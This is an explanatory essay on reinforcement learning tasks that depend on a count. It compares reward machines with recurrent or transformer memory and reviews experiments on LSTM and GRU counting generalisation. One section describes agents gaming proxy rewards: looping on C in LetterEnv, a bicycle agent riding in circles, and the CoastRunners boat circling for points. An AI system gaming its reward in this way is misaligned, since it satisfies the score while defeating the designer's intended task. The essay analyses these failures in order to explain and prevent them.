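# Learned memory or an explicit counter for reinforcement learning tasks that depend on a count

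## Counting tasks and the two places where a count can be kept

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer's code calculates after each step. For many tasks, the code can calculate it from the current situation alone, for example by checking whether a robot has reached its charger. In a counting task, such as "visit C exactly as often as you visited A", the agent's current position isn't enough to determine whether it has obeyed, so something must have kept a tally since the start.

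A count can be kept in the reward or in the agent. The designer can write it into the reward as a small automaton that counts up and down as the agent moves, and this count determines the reward the agent receives. The agent can also keep a count in its neural network, if the network has a learned memory, and use it to choose actions. The two counts serve different purposes, and some tasks need only one of them.

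### States, rewards and events

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definition. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state until a terminal state or a time limit. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at most 1.

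A reward of the form r(s, a, s′) is a Markov reward. It depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so stepping onto C earns the same reward the first time and the tenth. A history-dependent reward, usually called "non-Markovian" in the literature, can give different rewards for the same step depending on what happened earlier in the episode. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) argues that this is the more natural model for many goals, because what people want is often a property of a whole sequence of behaviour. However, the efficient solution methods for Markov decision processes do not directly apply to history-dependent rewards. The usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the history to the state and then use the ordinary methods.

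Usually, very little of the history matters. An event is something relevant to the task that happened at a step, such as "the agent reached A". A labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes one step of the environment and returns the set of events that occurred in it. In a grid world it looks up the agent's cell, but with camera images somebody has to build a detector. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) warn in *Neural Reward Machines* that learning one for a realistic environment can take a great deal of labelled data. The detector's accuracy matters more than usual for counting, because a single missed visit to A leaves the tally wrong for the rest of the episode.

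### The LetterEnv task

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) introduced LetterEnv, a small grid world that shows the problem in about its simplest form. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and observes its own coordinates and the letter on its current cell, if there is one. One cell carries the letter A and another carries C. Each time the agent visits A, the cell has a 1/2 probability of permanently turning into B. The agent must keep visiting A until it turns into B, visit B, and then visit C as many times as it visited A. The correct sequence is therefore N A's, one B and N C's, such as AAABCCC if A turns into B on the third visit.

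The original paper draws N from a uniform distribution over all the natural numbers instead of using the coin flip. No such distribution exists, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to one. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen et al., 2025), which is based on a later version of the code, describes the task with the probability of 1/2.

Under that rule, the probability of a given N is 2^−N, so half of all episodes have N = 1, the average is 2, and N exceeds 10 about once in a thousand episodes. An agent that trains under the rule hardly ever meets a long count, so anyone who wants to know whether it can count to 30 has to test that deliberately. The coin flips are also independent. The next visit to A has a one-half chance of turning the cell however often the agent has been there, so the count is useless for predicting what the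 environment will do. The agent therefore has a reason to remember the count only if the reward depends on it.

The correct reward depends on the agent's history. The third visit to C should complete the task if the agent visited A three times, but should earn no reward if it visited A four times, even though the coordinates, letter and action are the same in both cases.

### Reward machines and the pigeonhole argument

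Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine as a way to write down history-dependent rewards. It is a finite automaton that reads events and pays rewards. In its simple form it consists of:

- a finite set of states U, with a starting state u₀ and a set F of terminal states;
- a transition function δ_u(u, σ), which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set σ of events at this step;
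- a reward function δ_r(u, σ), which gives the number to pay.

(The general form pays out a whole Markov reward function in each machine state instead of a number. Nothing about counting turns on the difference.)

In their example, an agent in an office has to fetch coffee and bring it to a desk without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in u₀ and moves to u₁ when the agent picks up coffee, outputting a reward of 0. If the agent reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, the machine outputs a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward in either state. The reward for walking into the office is therefore 1 or 0 depending on whether the agent picked up coffee first, which makes it history-dependent when the state includes only the grid. But the reward is Markov over pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state, and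 any standard learning algorithm can work with those pairs. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as maintaining enough memory to turn the reward "back into" an ordinary Markov one.

Two states are enough to remember whether the coffee came first, but counting the agent's visits to A takes a separate state for each possible count. The designer fixes the number of states in advance.

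Suppose a reward machine with m states gave the correct rewards in LetterEnv for every N. From a fresh start, it could see one A, two A's, and so on up to m + 1 A's. These m + 1 histories have only m states to end in, so at least two of them, with i and j A's, where i < j, end in the same state. Now suppose both histories continue with a B and then i C's. The machine's behavior depends only on its current state and the incoming events, so it gives the same rewards in both cases. But the last C completes the task after i visits to A and leaves it unfinished after j visits, so the machine gives the wrong reward in one of the two cases. The argument works for any m, so adding states does not help.

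This follows from the pigeonhole principle and is a standard result about finite automata. Lecture notes from Boston University prove the general version, that an automaton needs at least k states to tell apart k strings, meaning that for any two of them some continuation is acceptable after one but not the other. Slides from the University of Washington give the proof for strings of 0s followed by equally many 1s, which is LetterEnv without the B.

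Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They list rewards that depend on properties no regular expression can capture, "such as counting how many times a state has been reached", among those outside their formalism. They write that supporting such rewards would require an external memory, which they leave to future work. The quoted phrase is a bit too strong if read literally. A two-state machine can track whether a count is odd or even, and a larger one can count exactly up to any limit the designer picks beforehand, but no reward machine can count without a limit.

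The machine for a fixed limit K has one state for each number of visits to A, from 0 to K, and, after B appears, one state for each number of visits to C still required, from K down to 1. This gives 2K + 1 working states and one terminal state. The online course chapter *Nonregular Languages* makes the same point about strings of a's followed by equally many b's.

The impossibility matters less than it might seem, at least for LetterEnv as it stands. With K = 10, the machine has 21 working states and handles all but one episode in 1,024. Every real episode also has a time limit, which caps N, so a big enough machine always exists. In practice, though, the machine grows with the cap, and a designer who raises the cap has to build a new machine. Bester and colleagues needed complex algorithms to generate such machines for a harder task about mail and coffee, and they complained that the results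 were difficult to check. Their alternative, a reward machine with counters, handles every N in LetterEnv with two working states.

### What the reward has to remember and what the policy has to remember

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines the two kinds of memory separately. The reward memory length of a task is the smallest n such that the last n observations and actions predict the current reward as well as the full history does. The transition memory length is defined the same way for predicting the next observation. The policy memory length is the smallest n such that the agent's choice of action depends only on the last n observations and actions. The paper proves that every task has at least one optimal policy whose memory length is no greater than the larger of the task's reward and transition memory lengths.

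This is only an upper bound, and it can far exceed the memory an optimal policy needs. In one of the paper's examples, a family of simulated robot tasks, the agent receives its entire reward at the end of the episode. The reward memory length is therefore the whole episode, but an optimal policy needs only the current observation.

LetterEnv has such a gap too, because computing the reward requires the full count but the policy can do without it. In the automaton that Bester and colleagues drew for it, the episode ends and the agent gets its reward of 1 as soon as the visits to C match the visits to A. An agent can therefore keep returning to C until the episode ends and collect the reward for every N without ever knowing N. It only has to remember one bit, whether B has appeared. A result from Varricchione and colleagues is consistent with this. An agent that could read only whether any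 visits were still owed learned the task, while an agent that could read the complete record had not learned it by the end of training.

A designer who wants the policy itself to count has to let the agent decide when to stop, for instance by cancelling the reward if it steps on C even one time too many. The instruction then becomes "exactly as often", so the agent must detect when it has reached the required count.

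The older place for an agent to keep such a count is the hidden state of a recurrent network, a vector of fixed size that the policy carries from step to step. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how the network computes a new hidden state at each step from the previous one, the current observation and the previous action, so the vector at time t has to summarize everything before it. The common designs are the LSTM and the GRU, which add learned gates that control how much of the old vector survives each update. The vector resets at the start of every episode. Each step takes the same amount of computation however long the episode has lasted, but *MATE* (2026) notes that recurrent agents can be hard to optimize over long horizons. For the agent to count visits to A, training has to find an update that changes the vector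 in a consistent way at every A and preserves the count between visits. The design doesn't guarantee that this update will keep working past the largest count in training.

A transformer policy stores a representation of each step in a window of recent history instead of summarizing the past. When it has to act, it uses attention, which assigns a weight to every stored step and combines the representations according to those weights. Information from any step in the window is therefore available directly, rather than through a long chain of updates. However, computation grows with the length of the history, and the window is finite, so a visit to A that has dropped out of it is lost to the count unless another part of the network has recorded it. Ni and colleagues found that transformers could use an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, but found no improvement in credit assignment, the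 separate problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Recalling one observation is also a different skill from adding up many, so the ability to recall a distant observation does not imply a correct count.

### Three set-ups

A counter in the reward and a memory in the policy combine into three set-ups that a designer might actually build:

- **(a) A Markov proxy reward with a memory policy.** The designer replaces the true goal with a Markov reward that cannot fully express it, say a point for each visit to C, gives the agent a recurrent or transformer network, and hopes that the network will do the counting.
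- **(b) A counting reward whose counter is hidden from a memory policy.** An automaton keeps the count and pays accordingly, but the agent sees only the environment. Whatever it needs to know about the count, it has to reconstruct from its own history.
- **(c) A counting reward whose counter the policy can read.** The agent receives the automaton's configuration, meaning its current state together with its counter values or stack contents, alongside the state of the environment.

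Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, gives a clear example of (b), though with finite automata, which can only count up to a limit or in cycles. The agent sees every symbol the automaton reads but never its state. The state is a fixed function of the symbols so far, so the agent has all the information it needs but must learn to compute the state. In (c), the computation is already done for the agent. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, point out that if the machine's state captures everything relevant about the past, adding it to the observation makes even a partially observable environment Markov.

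Papers that compare "recurrent networks" with "automata" are usually comparing (b) with (c). Umili and colleagues did so in a Minecraft-like grid, with tasks such as reaching a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. Both agents used the same learning algorithm and earned rewards from the same automaton. One had a recurrent network and saw only the rewards, while the other also had the automaton and a correct labelling function. The recurrent agent generally did much worse and often settled early on a mediocre policy. Varricchione and colleagues made a similar comparison in a continuous world of moving balls, with the same task for both agents, and the agent that could read the automaton again did better. Both comparisons are fair tests of what an agent gains from seeing the counter, but they do not test whether the designer needed a counter in the reward, because every agent's reward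 used one.

Set-up (a) has a further problem that would remain even if recurrent networks and transformers counted perfectly. The bound from Ni and colleagues implies that some optimal policy needs no memory when the reward is Markov and the agent observes the full state, because the reward and transition memory lengths are then both at most 1. In LetterEnv the agent cannot see from a distance whether A has turned into B, so memory may still help. But because of the coin flip, the number of visits to A doesn't affect what happens next, and under a Markov proxy reward it doesn't affect the reward either. If each visit to C earns a point, the best policy is to step on and off C until time runs out, and an agent that has counted its visits to A perfectly has no reason to stop at N.

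## Rewarding a counting task without a counter

Suppose the designer adds a "stop" action to LetterEnv, so that the agent has to decide when it has done enough. The episode ends only when the agent stops or time runs out, and the agent succeeds only if it has visited C exactly N times when it stops. Bester and colleagues' mail-and-coffee task already has a similar rule, in which the agent must make one coffee for each person whose mail it has collected and fails immediately if it gets the number wrong.

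Two more changes keep the example solely about counting. A lamp lights up when the agent first steps onto B and stays lit, and the agent can see the lamp and every letter in the grid. The agent can earn either of the proxy rewards below only while the lamp is lit. Otherwise, the quickest way to earn points at C would be to walk straight there, ignoring A and B.

### Two proxies with numbers

Suppose the time limit is 100 steps, the agent starts next to A, and C is five steps from B. Revisiting a cell takes two steps, one off it and one back on. An agent that wastes no steps reaches B at step 2N + 1 and C at step 2N + 6.

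The first proxy gives one point for each visit to C. After arriving, the agent has time for 48 − N visits in total, an average of 46. If it obeys the instruction, it earns N points, an average of 2. So the best policy is to keep returning to C until time runs out.

The second proxy gives a reward of one for stopping on C and nothing for the visits. With any discounting, the best policy stops the first time it reaches C. That is correct when N = 1, which happens in half of all episodes.

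| Policy | Average return, one point per visit to C | Average return, one point for stopping on C | Episodes that follow the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to C until time runs out | 46 | 0 | None |
| Stop on the first visit to C | 1 | 1 | Half |
| Stop on the Nth visit to C | 2 | 0.98 | All |

(The first column of returns has no discounting. The second uses γ = 0.99, counted from the agent's first arrival at C. The last row ignores episodes with N above 23, where even a perfect counter runs out of time. They come up about once in eight million.)

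Under both proxies, the only policy that does the task correctly earns less than one that doesn't. The gap is very large under the first proxy. Under the second it is about 2%, because an agent that makes N visits collects its point 2(N − 1) steps later than one that stops at once.

A designer might try to repair the first proxy by subtracting c points for every step. Another visit to C takes two steps, so its net reward is 1 − 2c points. If c is below one half, another visit is worth making for as long as there is time, and if c is above one half, it never is. The agent needs to go back N − 1 times and then stop, but it is in the same state each time, so the net reward for another visit is also the same.

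The second proxy gives a better success rate, one half. No agent can do better if its choice of when to stop doesn't depend on N, because no value of N has a probability above one half. A designer who looks only at the average success rate might think the agent has half learned to count, but it stops at once and is always wrong on long counts.

### Two real agents that went in circles

Real agents have found policies like the one in the table's first row. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They added a shaping reward, which is extra reward meant to guide learning, and the agent learned to ride in a loop to collect it repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping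 to rewards that are not "potential-based", meaning roughly that they don't cancel out when the agent returns to where it started.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the other case, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and used the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more than human players on average.

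DeepMind (2020) classes the boat as another shaping failure, in which the reward for hitting blocks changed the optimal policy. That seems right, and it means the learning algorithm worked correctly, since the agent found a policy that earned more reward than the one the designers had in mind.

The two cases show that agents find repeatable rewards in practice, even when exploiting them takes careful timing. The cell C under the first proxy is much easier to exploit than the lagoon. Neither case is a counting task, though. To stop the boat from collecting reward repeatedly in the lagoon, the reward would only have to depend on which targets the boat had already hit, and a finite reward machine can keep track of that.

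### Why a Markov reward never pays for the count

Cleverer proxies run into the same trouble as the two above. The general argument has three premises:

1. The agent observes the full state of the environment, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action.
2. The reward is Markov.
3. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

Write Q(s, a) for the best expected return that an agent can get after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the equation

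Q(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Nothing that happened before s appears anywhere in it. Two agents in the same state have the same prospects, whatever they did to get there, so an action that is best for one is best for the other. Some optimal policy therefore uses only the current state, as the memory bound from Ni and colleagues already implied. A recurrent policy can match its return but can't beat it, so there is no extra return to be had from counting.

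The counting policy, however, has to act differently in the same state at different times. Standing on C with the lamp lit, it stops if it has made N visits and leaves if it hasn't. If a Markov reward made this policy optimal, stopping and leaving would both be optimal in that state, and an agent that always stopped on its first visit would do just as well. A Markov reward can therefore at best make counting and not counting equally good. The second proxy does this if γ = 1 and time is unlimited, since every policy that eventually stops on C then earns exactly one point.

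Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) conclude more generally in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if every optimal policy for a goal depends on history, and the agent maximizes its expected return, no Markov reward has the same optimal policy.

Their example shows why the proviso matters. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between an action worth 0 and an action worth 1. If the objective is the average return minus a large enough penalty for variance, the best policy is to pick the opposite of the first reward so that the total is always 1, which requires remembering the first reward. Something similar works in LetterEnv. If the reward is +1 for each visit to A and −1 for each visit to C, the undiscounted total is the number of visits to C that the agent still has to make. A large penalty on the variance of that total would favour an agent that has the same number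 of visits left at the end of every episode, and such an agent has to keep track of N. Under the ordinary objective, the agent just learns from the same reward to avoid C.

A time limit complicates the argument slightly, because the best action can then depend on how many steps are left. Another visit to C takes two steps, for example, so it is impossible with only one left. Some optimal policy then uses only the current state and a clock, so there is still no reward for counting. But a clock can be a good substitute for a count. In the example above, the agent first reaches C at step 8 if N = 1 and at step 10 if N = 2, so its arrival time reveals N. An agent with a clock and no memory could follow the rule "if on C at step 8 or step 12, stop", and it would be right whenever N is 1 or 2, which is three quarters of all episodes. Neither proxy rewards this rule, but a reward that checked the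 count would. A test for counting should therefore vary how long the trip takes, because otherwise a success rate above one half could come from timing alone.

### What a Markov reward can express

The argument so far concerns which policy comes out best. A more basic question is whether a Markov reward can rank whole episodes in the right order. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using an imaginary designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can describe her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. They prove that for each kind of description, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward captures.

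One of its examples has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that pick a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies optimal, because if either action is optimal in each state, so is every combination of actions. The tie between counting and stopping immediately in LetterEnv arises in much the same way.

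Abel and colleagues also checked that such cases are not rare constructions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching Markov reward, and the share that did have one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But these numbers don't measure how often counting tasks lack a Markov reward, because policies in the paper choose an action from the current state alone, so Alice can't list a policy that keeps a count.

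Rankings of trajectories don't have that restriction, and for them the failure in LetterEnv takes only a few lines to prove. Consider an agent that has just made its first visit to C, and two ways in which the episode might continue:

- **Ending X:** stop now.
- **Ending Y:** visit C once more, then stop.

The designer prefers X if N = 1 and Y if N = 2. With a Markov reward, the return of an episode is the return of its beginning plus γ^t times the return of its ending, where t is the length of the beginning. X and Y start from the same state, and each contains the same steps whether N is 1 or 2. Discounting can shrink the difference between their returns but can't reverse it, so if X has the higher return after one visit to A, it also has the higher return after two.

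Abel and colleagues provide a polynomial-time algorithm that uses a linear program to find a Markov reward that fits the designer's ranking of episodes, or reports that none exists. The four episodes in this argument would be valid input once the designer added idle steps after the stop to make them equally long, and the algorithm would have to report that no Markov reward fits.

Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over histories and add one axiom to the four standard axioms of expected-utility theory. Under the new axiom, in effect, putting the same step t before two possible futures keeps the direction of the preference between them and multiplies its strength by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Their main theorem, which they have formalized in the proof checker Lean, is that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold. Because the factor can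 depend on the step, the theorem covers more than the usual fixed discount. But the counting task in LetterEnv breaks the new axiom, because an extra visit to A has to reverse the preference between X and Y and the factor can't be negative.

A reward with no memory of the past fails even when N is fixed. In "visit C exactly twice, then stop", the designer prefers Y after the first visit and X after the second. A reward machine with a handful of states solves that task. These theorems therefore show only that the reward needs some memory, and the separate pigeonhole argument is needed to show that no fixed number of machine states is enough for every N.

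They also hold only for a particular definition of the state. If the state includes the number of visits owed, X and Y no longer start from the same state in the two cases, and a Markov reward can easily distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for the variance example. They let the designer observe more than the agent does, so the reward can be Markov in what the designer observes even if it depends on history in what the agent observes. This is set-up (b), where the designer has the counter.

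### Ways around the argument

Real agents rarely observe the full state, which makes memory valuable. This is the first argument for set-up (a), but the count is worth remembering only if something hidden in the environment depends on it.

Partial observation can give an agent a reason to count. Suppose C is a dispenser that gains a token whenever the agent visits A. Each visit to C releases a token worth one point, but the agent loses 100 points if it visits when the dispenser is empty. An agent that can't see how many tokens are left has a strong reason to count, and the reward is Markov in the full state. However, the environment now stores the count as the number of tokens in the dispenser. Some practical tasks probably work like this, such as one where a robot must bring out as many boxes as it put into a closed cupboard. The designer of such a task may not need to write a counter, because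 the reward can check what is in the cupboard. Nothing in LetterEnv stores the count this way, so partial observation gives the agent no reason to remember N.

A second possibility is that the network learns to count by accident. Its memory vector could easily carry some trace of how often the agent has visited A. But the agent would also have to act on that trace, and under the first proxy, stopping at N loses the agent 44 points on average, so training discourages it. Under the second proxy this pressure is weaker, and without discounting it disappears. Even then, stopping at N is only one of many stopping rules that earn the same point, so the reward does not lead training to settle on it or to keep it once found. An accidental count might still be a useful starting point for later training, if the later reward depends on whether the agent used the count.

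The remaining suggestion, which is the most practical, is to drop the proxy and check the outcome. The agent receives one point at the end if its visits to C equal its visits to A, regardless of what else it does. This reward makes the correct policy optimal, but it isn't Markov.

Bowling and colleagues give the general recipe behind it. Let u(h) be the value that the designer puts on a history h. When a step t follows h, pay the change in value,

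r(t; h) = u(h · t) − u(h),

where h · t is the history with t added. Over an episode, these payments add up to the value of the final history minus the value of the empty one. For the counting task, u is 1 for a history that ends with a correct stop and 0 for any other, so the agent gets nothing until it stops and then gets either one point or none. The recipe works for any goal that satisfies the four standard axioms. Its drawback, as they point out, is that computing the payment can require a complete memory of the history.

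LetterEnv needs far less than that, only the order of events and the number of visits owed. But something has to keep track of that number. If a person watches each episode and approves or rejects it, which is close to one of the remedies OpenAI suggested after the boat example, the person does the counting. If a script checks the log afterwards, it has to add up the visits over the whole episode. If the designer codes the check into the environment as a comparison of two variables, those variables have to go up by one at every visit from the first step onward, which makes them counters.

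## Training a recurrent network to count

In set-up (b), a recurrent policy has to keep the count in its hidden state. Before asking whether reward alone can teach it to do this, it helps to know how well recurrent networks count in an easier case, where the training data contain the correct answer after every symbol.

Most of these experiments use strings of brackets. A string belongs to the language Dyck-1 if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones and never closes a bracket that it hasn't opened. For example, "(())()" belongs to Dyck-1, but "())(" doesn't. A network reading such a string has to keep track of how many brackets are still open, much as the agent in LetterEnv has to keep track of how many more times it must visit C. Another common test is aⁿbⁿ, a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's.

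### How a memory cell can count

The simplest recurrent network has a memory of one number, h, and a linear update:

h_t = U · h_{t−1} + a for an opening bracket,
h_t = U · h_{t−1} + b for a closing bracket.

U is the fraction of the old value kept at each step. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, 2023) proves that U = 1 and b = −a are necessary and sufficient for h to return to zero for every string with equal numbers of the two brackets, in any order, and for no other string.

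These conditions are sufficient because h is then always a times the number of brackets still open. A few short strings are enough to show that they are also necessary. After "()", the cell holds b + Ua, which must be zero. "(())" and "()()" must also end at zero, and setting their two results equal gives b − a = U(b − a). So either U = 1, in which case b = −a, or a = b. But if a = b, "()" ends at zero only if U = −1, and then the unbalanced string "((" also ends at zero.

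A cell that counts exactly therefore needs equal and opposite steps and no decay. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, worked out which common designs can do this.

The LSTM can. Each of its memory cells follows the rule

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t,

where the forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1 and the candidate c̃ lies between −1 and 1. With both gates fully open, a candidate of +1 at each A and −1 at each C makes the cell count up and down. At any other symbol, the input gate closes, the forget gate stays open and the count stays where it is.

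A network with ReLU units, which output max(0, x) and so have no upper limit, can also count. Weiss and colleagues use two units, one that goes up at each A and one that goes up at each C, and compare their values. A single unit is enough for Dyck-1 because the count never goes below zero.

A GRU updates its state by the rule h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t, with the candidate h̃ again between −1 and 1. The new value is a weighted average of the old value and the candidate, so it can never leave that range. One gate also controls both terms, so the cell can't keep all of its old value and add something to it. A GRU can imitate a counter over a limited range by taking small steps, but it then needs precise intermediate gate values, which are harder to find and maintain than fully open or closed ones. Simple recurrent networks with a tanh activation have a similar problem, because tanh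 also keeps values between −1 and 1.

The LSTM and ReLU counting that Weiss and colleagues call "unbounded" is limited by the size of the numbers a computer can store. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that at finite precision, both GRUs and ReLU networks with one hidden layer are exactly as powerful as finite automata, so the pigeonhole argument against reward machines applies to them as well. This hardly matters in practice for an LSTM or ReLU counter, because a standard 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, and few episodes last that long. The more serious limit is how precisely training sets the weights.

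### How a small leak spoils the count

The forget gate of an LSTM is a sigmoid function, which approaches 1 but reaches it only in the limit. Suppose that training leaves a cell with a retention factor U of 0.999 and steps of exactly +1 and −1, and that the network treats all brackets as closed once the value is zero or below. After n opening brackets, the cell holds (1 − Uⁿ)/(1 − U), which is a little less than n. It gets back to zero after m closing brackets, where

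m = ln(2 − Uⁿ) / (−ln U).

| Opening brackets | Value after them | Closing brackets needed to reach zero |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.7 | 24.4 |
| 33 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| 100 | 95.2 | 90.9 |
| 500 | 393.6 | 331.7 |

With 25 opening brackets, the value reaches zero after 24.4 closing ones. Brackets come in whole numbers, so the network first classifies the run as closed at the 25th closing bracket, which is correct, and the rounding hides the error. The shortest run it gets wrong is 33, which it classifies as closed one bracket too early. It classifies a run of 500 as closed after about 332 closing brackets, when 168 are still open. For short runs, the error grows roughly with the square of the length.

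This cell makes no mistakes on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 brackets, because it can handle the worst case, which is 25 opening brackets followed by 25 closing ones. Training on such strings would therefore produce no wrong answers. The loss also depends on how confident the network is, so it might still push the gate towards 1, but only weakly. The slope of a sigmoid is f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and about 0.001 at f = 0.999, so gradient descent moves the gate more slowly as it gets closer to 1.

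The leak may be worse for an agent than for a network processing brackets. Every symbol in a bracket string changes the count, but an agent spends much of its time walking, and the cell leaks at every step. If the agent still has to visit C five times and takes 250 steps to get there, the count falls from 5 to 3.9, and the agent will stop one visit early. Testing a recurrent policy only on larger values of N would not reveal this error, so the tests should also include long walks with small counts.

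### Trained on 50 brackets, tested on 1,000

Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten memory cells on aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 100, until they classified all the held-out strings of that size correctly. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. After that, it rejected strings with equal numbers of a's and b's and accepted those with one extra b. The GRU was already accepting an extra b at n = 39, within its training range. On 1,000 random strings with n up to about 200, many of them off by one or two symbols, the LSTM was right every time and the GRU 87% of the time.

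Plots of the LSTM's memory showed individual cells rising and then falling steadily, so it had learned to solve the task by counting. Its gates weren't fully open or closed, so the steps were slightly unequal and the error built up.

Suzgun and colleagues reported in 2019 that an LSTM with a single memory cell could learn Dyck-1 with 100% accuracy, but they tested it on strings of at most 100 brackets. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the experiment and extended it to 1,000 brackets.

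Each network had one recurrent cell and was trained on 10,000 Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 brackets. After every bracket, it had to predict which brackets could come next, which amounts to saying whether any bracket was still open. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position. Ten LSTMs and ten GRUs were trained for 30 passes through the data, and the version of each with the lowest loss on separate validation strings was kept. Many ReLU networks failed to learn the task at all, so 30 were trained and only the best ten were kept, which somewhat inflates the ReLU results.

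| Cell | Correct strings, length 2–50 (validation) | Correct strings, length 52–100 | Mean position of first error, length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | 100% (99.8–100%) | 917 (802–946) |
| ReLU | 97.5% | 74.2% (33.5–100%) | 872 (543 to no failure) |
| GRU | 100% | 92.5% (90.7–95.6%) | 473 (435–545) |

(The figures are averages over ten networks, with the lowest and highest in brackets.)

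At twice the training length, the LSTMs were almost perfect. At 20 times the training length, no LSTM or GRU got any of the 100 test strings completely right, and the only network that did was a ReLU network, which got 4% of them. An LSTM that made its first error at position 917 had read 917 brackets by then, but it never had to count past 500, because a balanced string of 1,000 brackets never has more than 500 open at once.

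To see how each cell failed, El-Naggar and colleagues built zigzag strings, which repeat j opening brackets followed by j closing ones until the string is 2,000 long. They used values of j from 10 to 1,000 and tested 60 networks of each type, taken from different stages of training. With j = 500, the count should climb to 500 and come back to zero at position 1,000. The three cells went wrong in different places:

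- **LSTMs** mostly failed shortly before position 1,000. They reached zero too early, so the steps down were larger overall than the steps up.
- **ReLU networks** mostly failed at position 1,000 itself, because the steps down were too small and the count hadn't reached zero. Others failed earlier, so the error could go either way.
- **GRUs** failed soon after the closing brackets began. Their steps down were relatively large when the count was high.

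LSTMs and GRUs did better on zigzags with shorter runs. A constant leak can't be the whole explanation, because the cell in the example above would fail sooner with shorter runs, at the 99th bracket with runs of 25 and the 832nd with runs of 500. El-Naggar and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that the step size depends on the current count. A designer therefore needs more than one long test, because two strings of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on how high the count goes and how often it returns to zero.

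El-Naggar and colleagues trained some of the networks for longer, up to 100 passes, and saw no additional benefit. Across the 60 LSTMs, the validation loss explained about half of the variation in the position of the first error, so it is some guide to how far an LSTM will count. For the ReLU networks, it explained only 9%. Few of the LSTMs had any saturated gates.

The later work on linear cells is easier to interpret because the correct weights are known. El-Naggar and colleagues (2023) trained linear cells on strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets to detect whether opening brackets outnumbered closing ones. Cells trained on 8 brackets scored 97% on strings of 20 and 93% on strings of 50, while cells trained on 2 scored 69% on both. With longer training strings, the learned weights were closer to the correct values, U = 1 and b = −a, but generally didn't reach them.

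In the doctoral thesis *What Really Counts*, El-Naggar (2024) started some networks with the correct weights, but training moved them away from those weights. El-Naggar also mapped the loss around the correct solution for a single ReLU cell and found that the loss was lowest elsewhere, under both of the standard loss functions tested. So even if gradient descent finds the lowest loss on short strings, it ends up with a slightly wrong counter.

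### Perfect counting at twice the training length

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that traditional recurrent networks "trivially achieve inductive counting". In their main task, the network reads a starting number followed by a row of identical symbols, and must output the next number at each symbol. If the starting number is 10, the correct outputs are 11, 12, 13 and so on. Training rows had up to 50 symbols and test rows had 51 to 100. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs both scored 100% with a single layer.

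The LSTM also scored 100% on the other five versions of the task, which included counting modulo 10 and keeping separate counts of several symbols. The simple network scored below 100% only when it had to keep ten separate counts, where it scored 94.5% with one layer.

The two sets of results are compatible, and differ mainly in the length of the test. Chang and Bisk tested at up to twice the training length, where El-Naggar's LSTMs were also almost perfect. The failures were at 20 times the training length, which Chang and Bisk didn't try with these networks.

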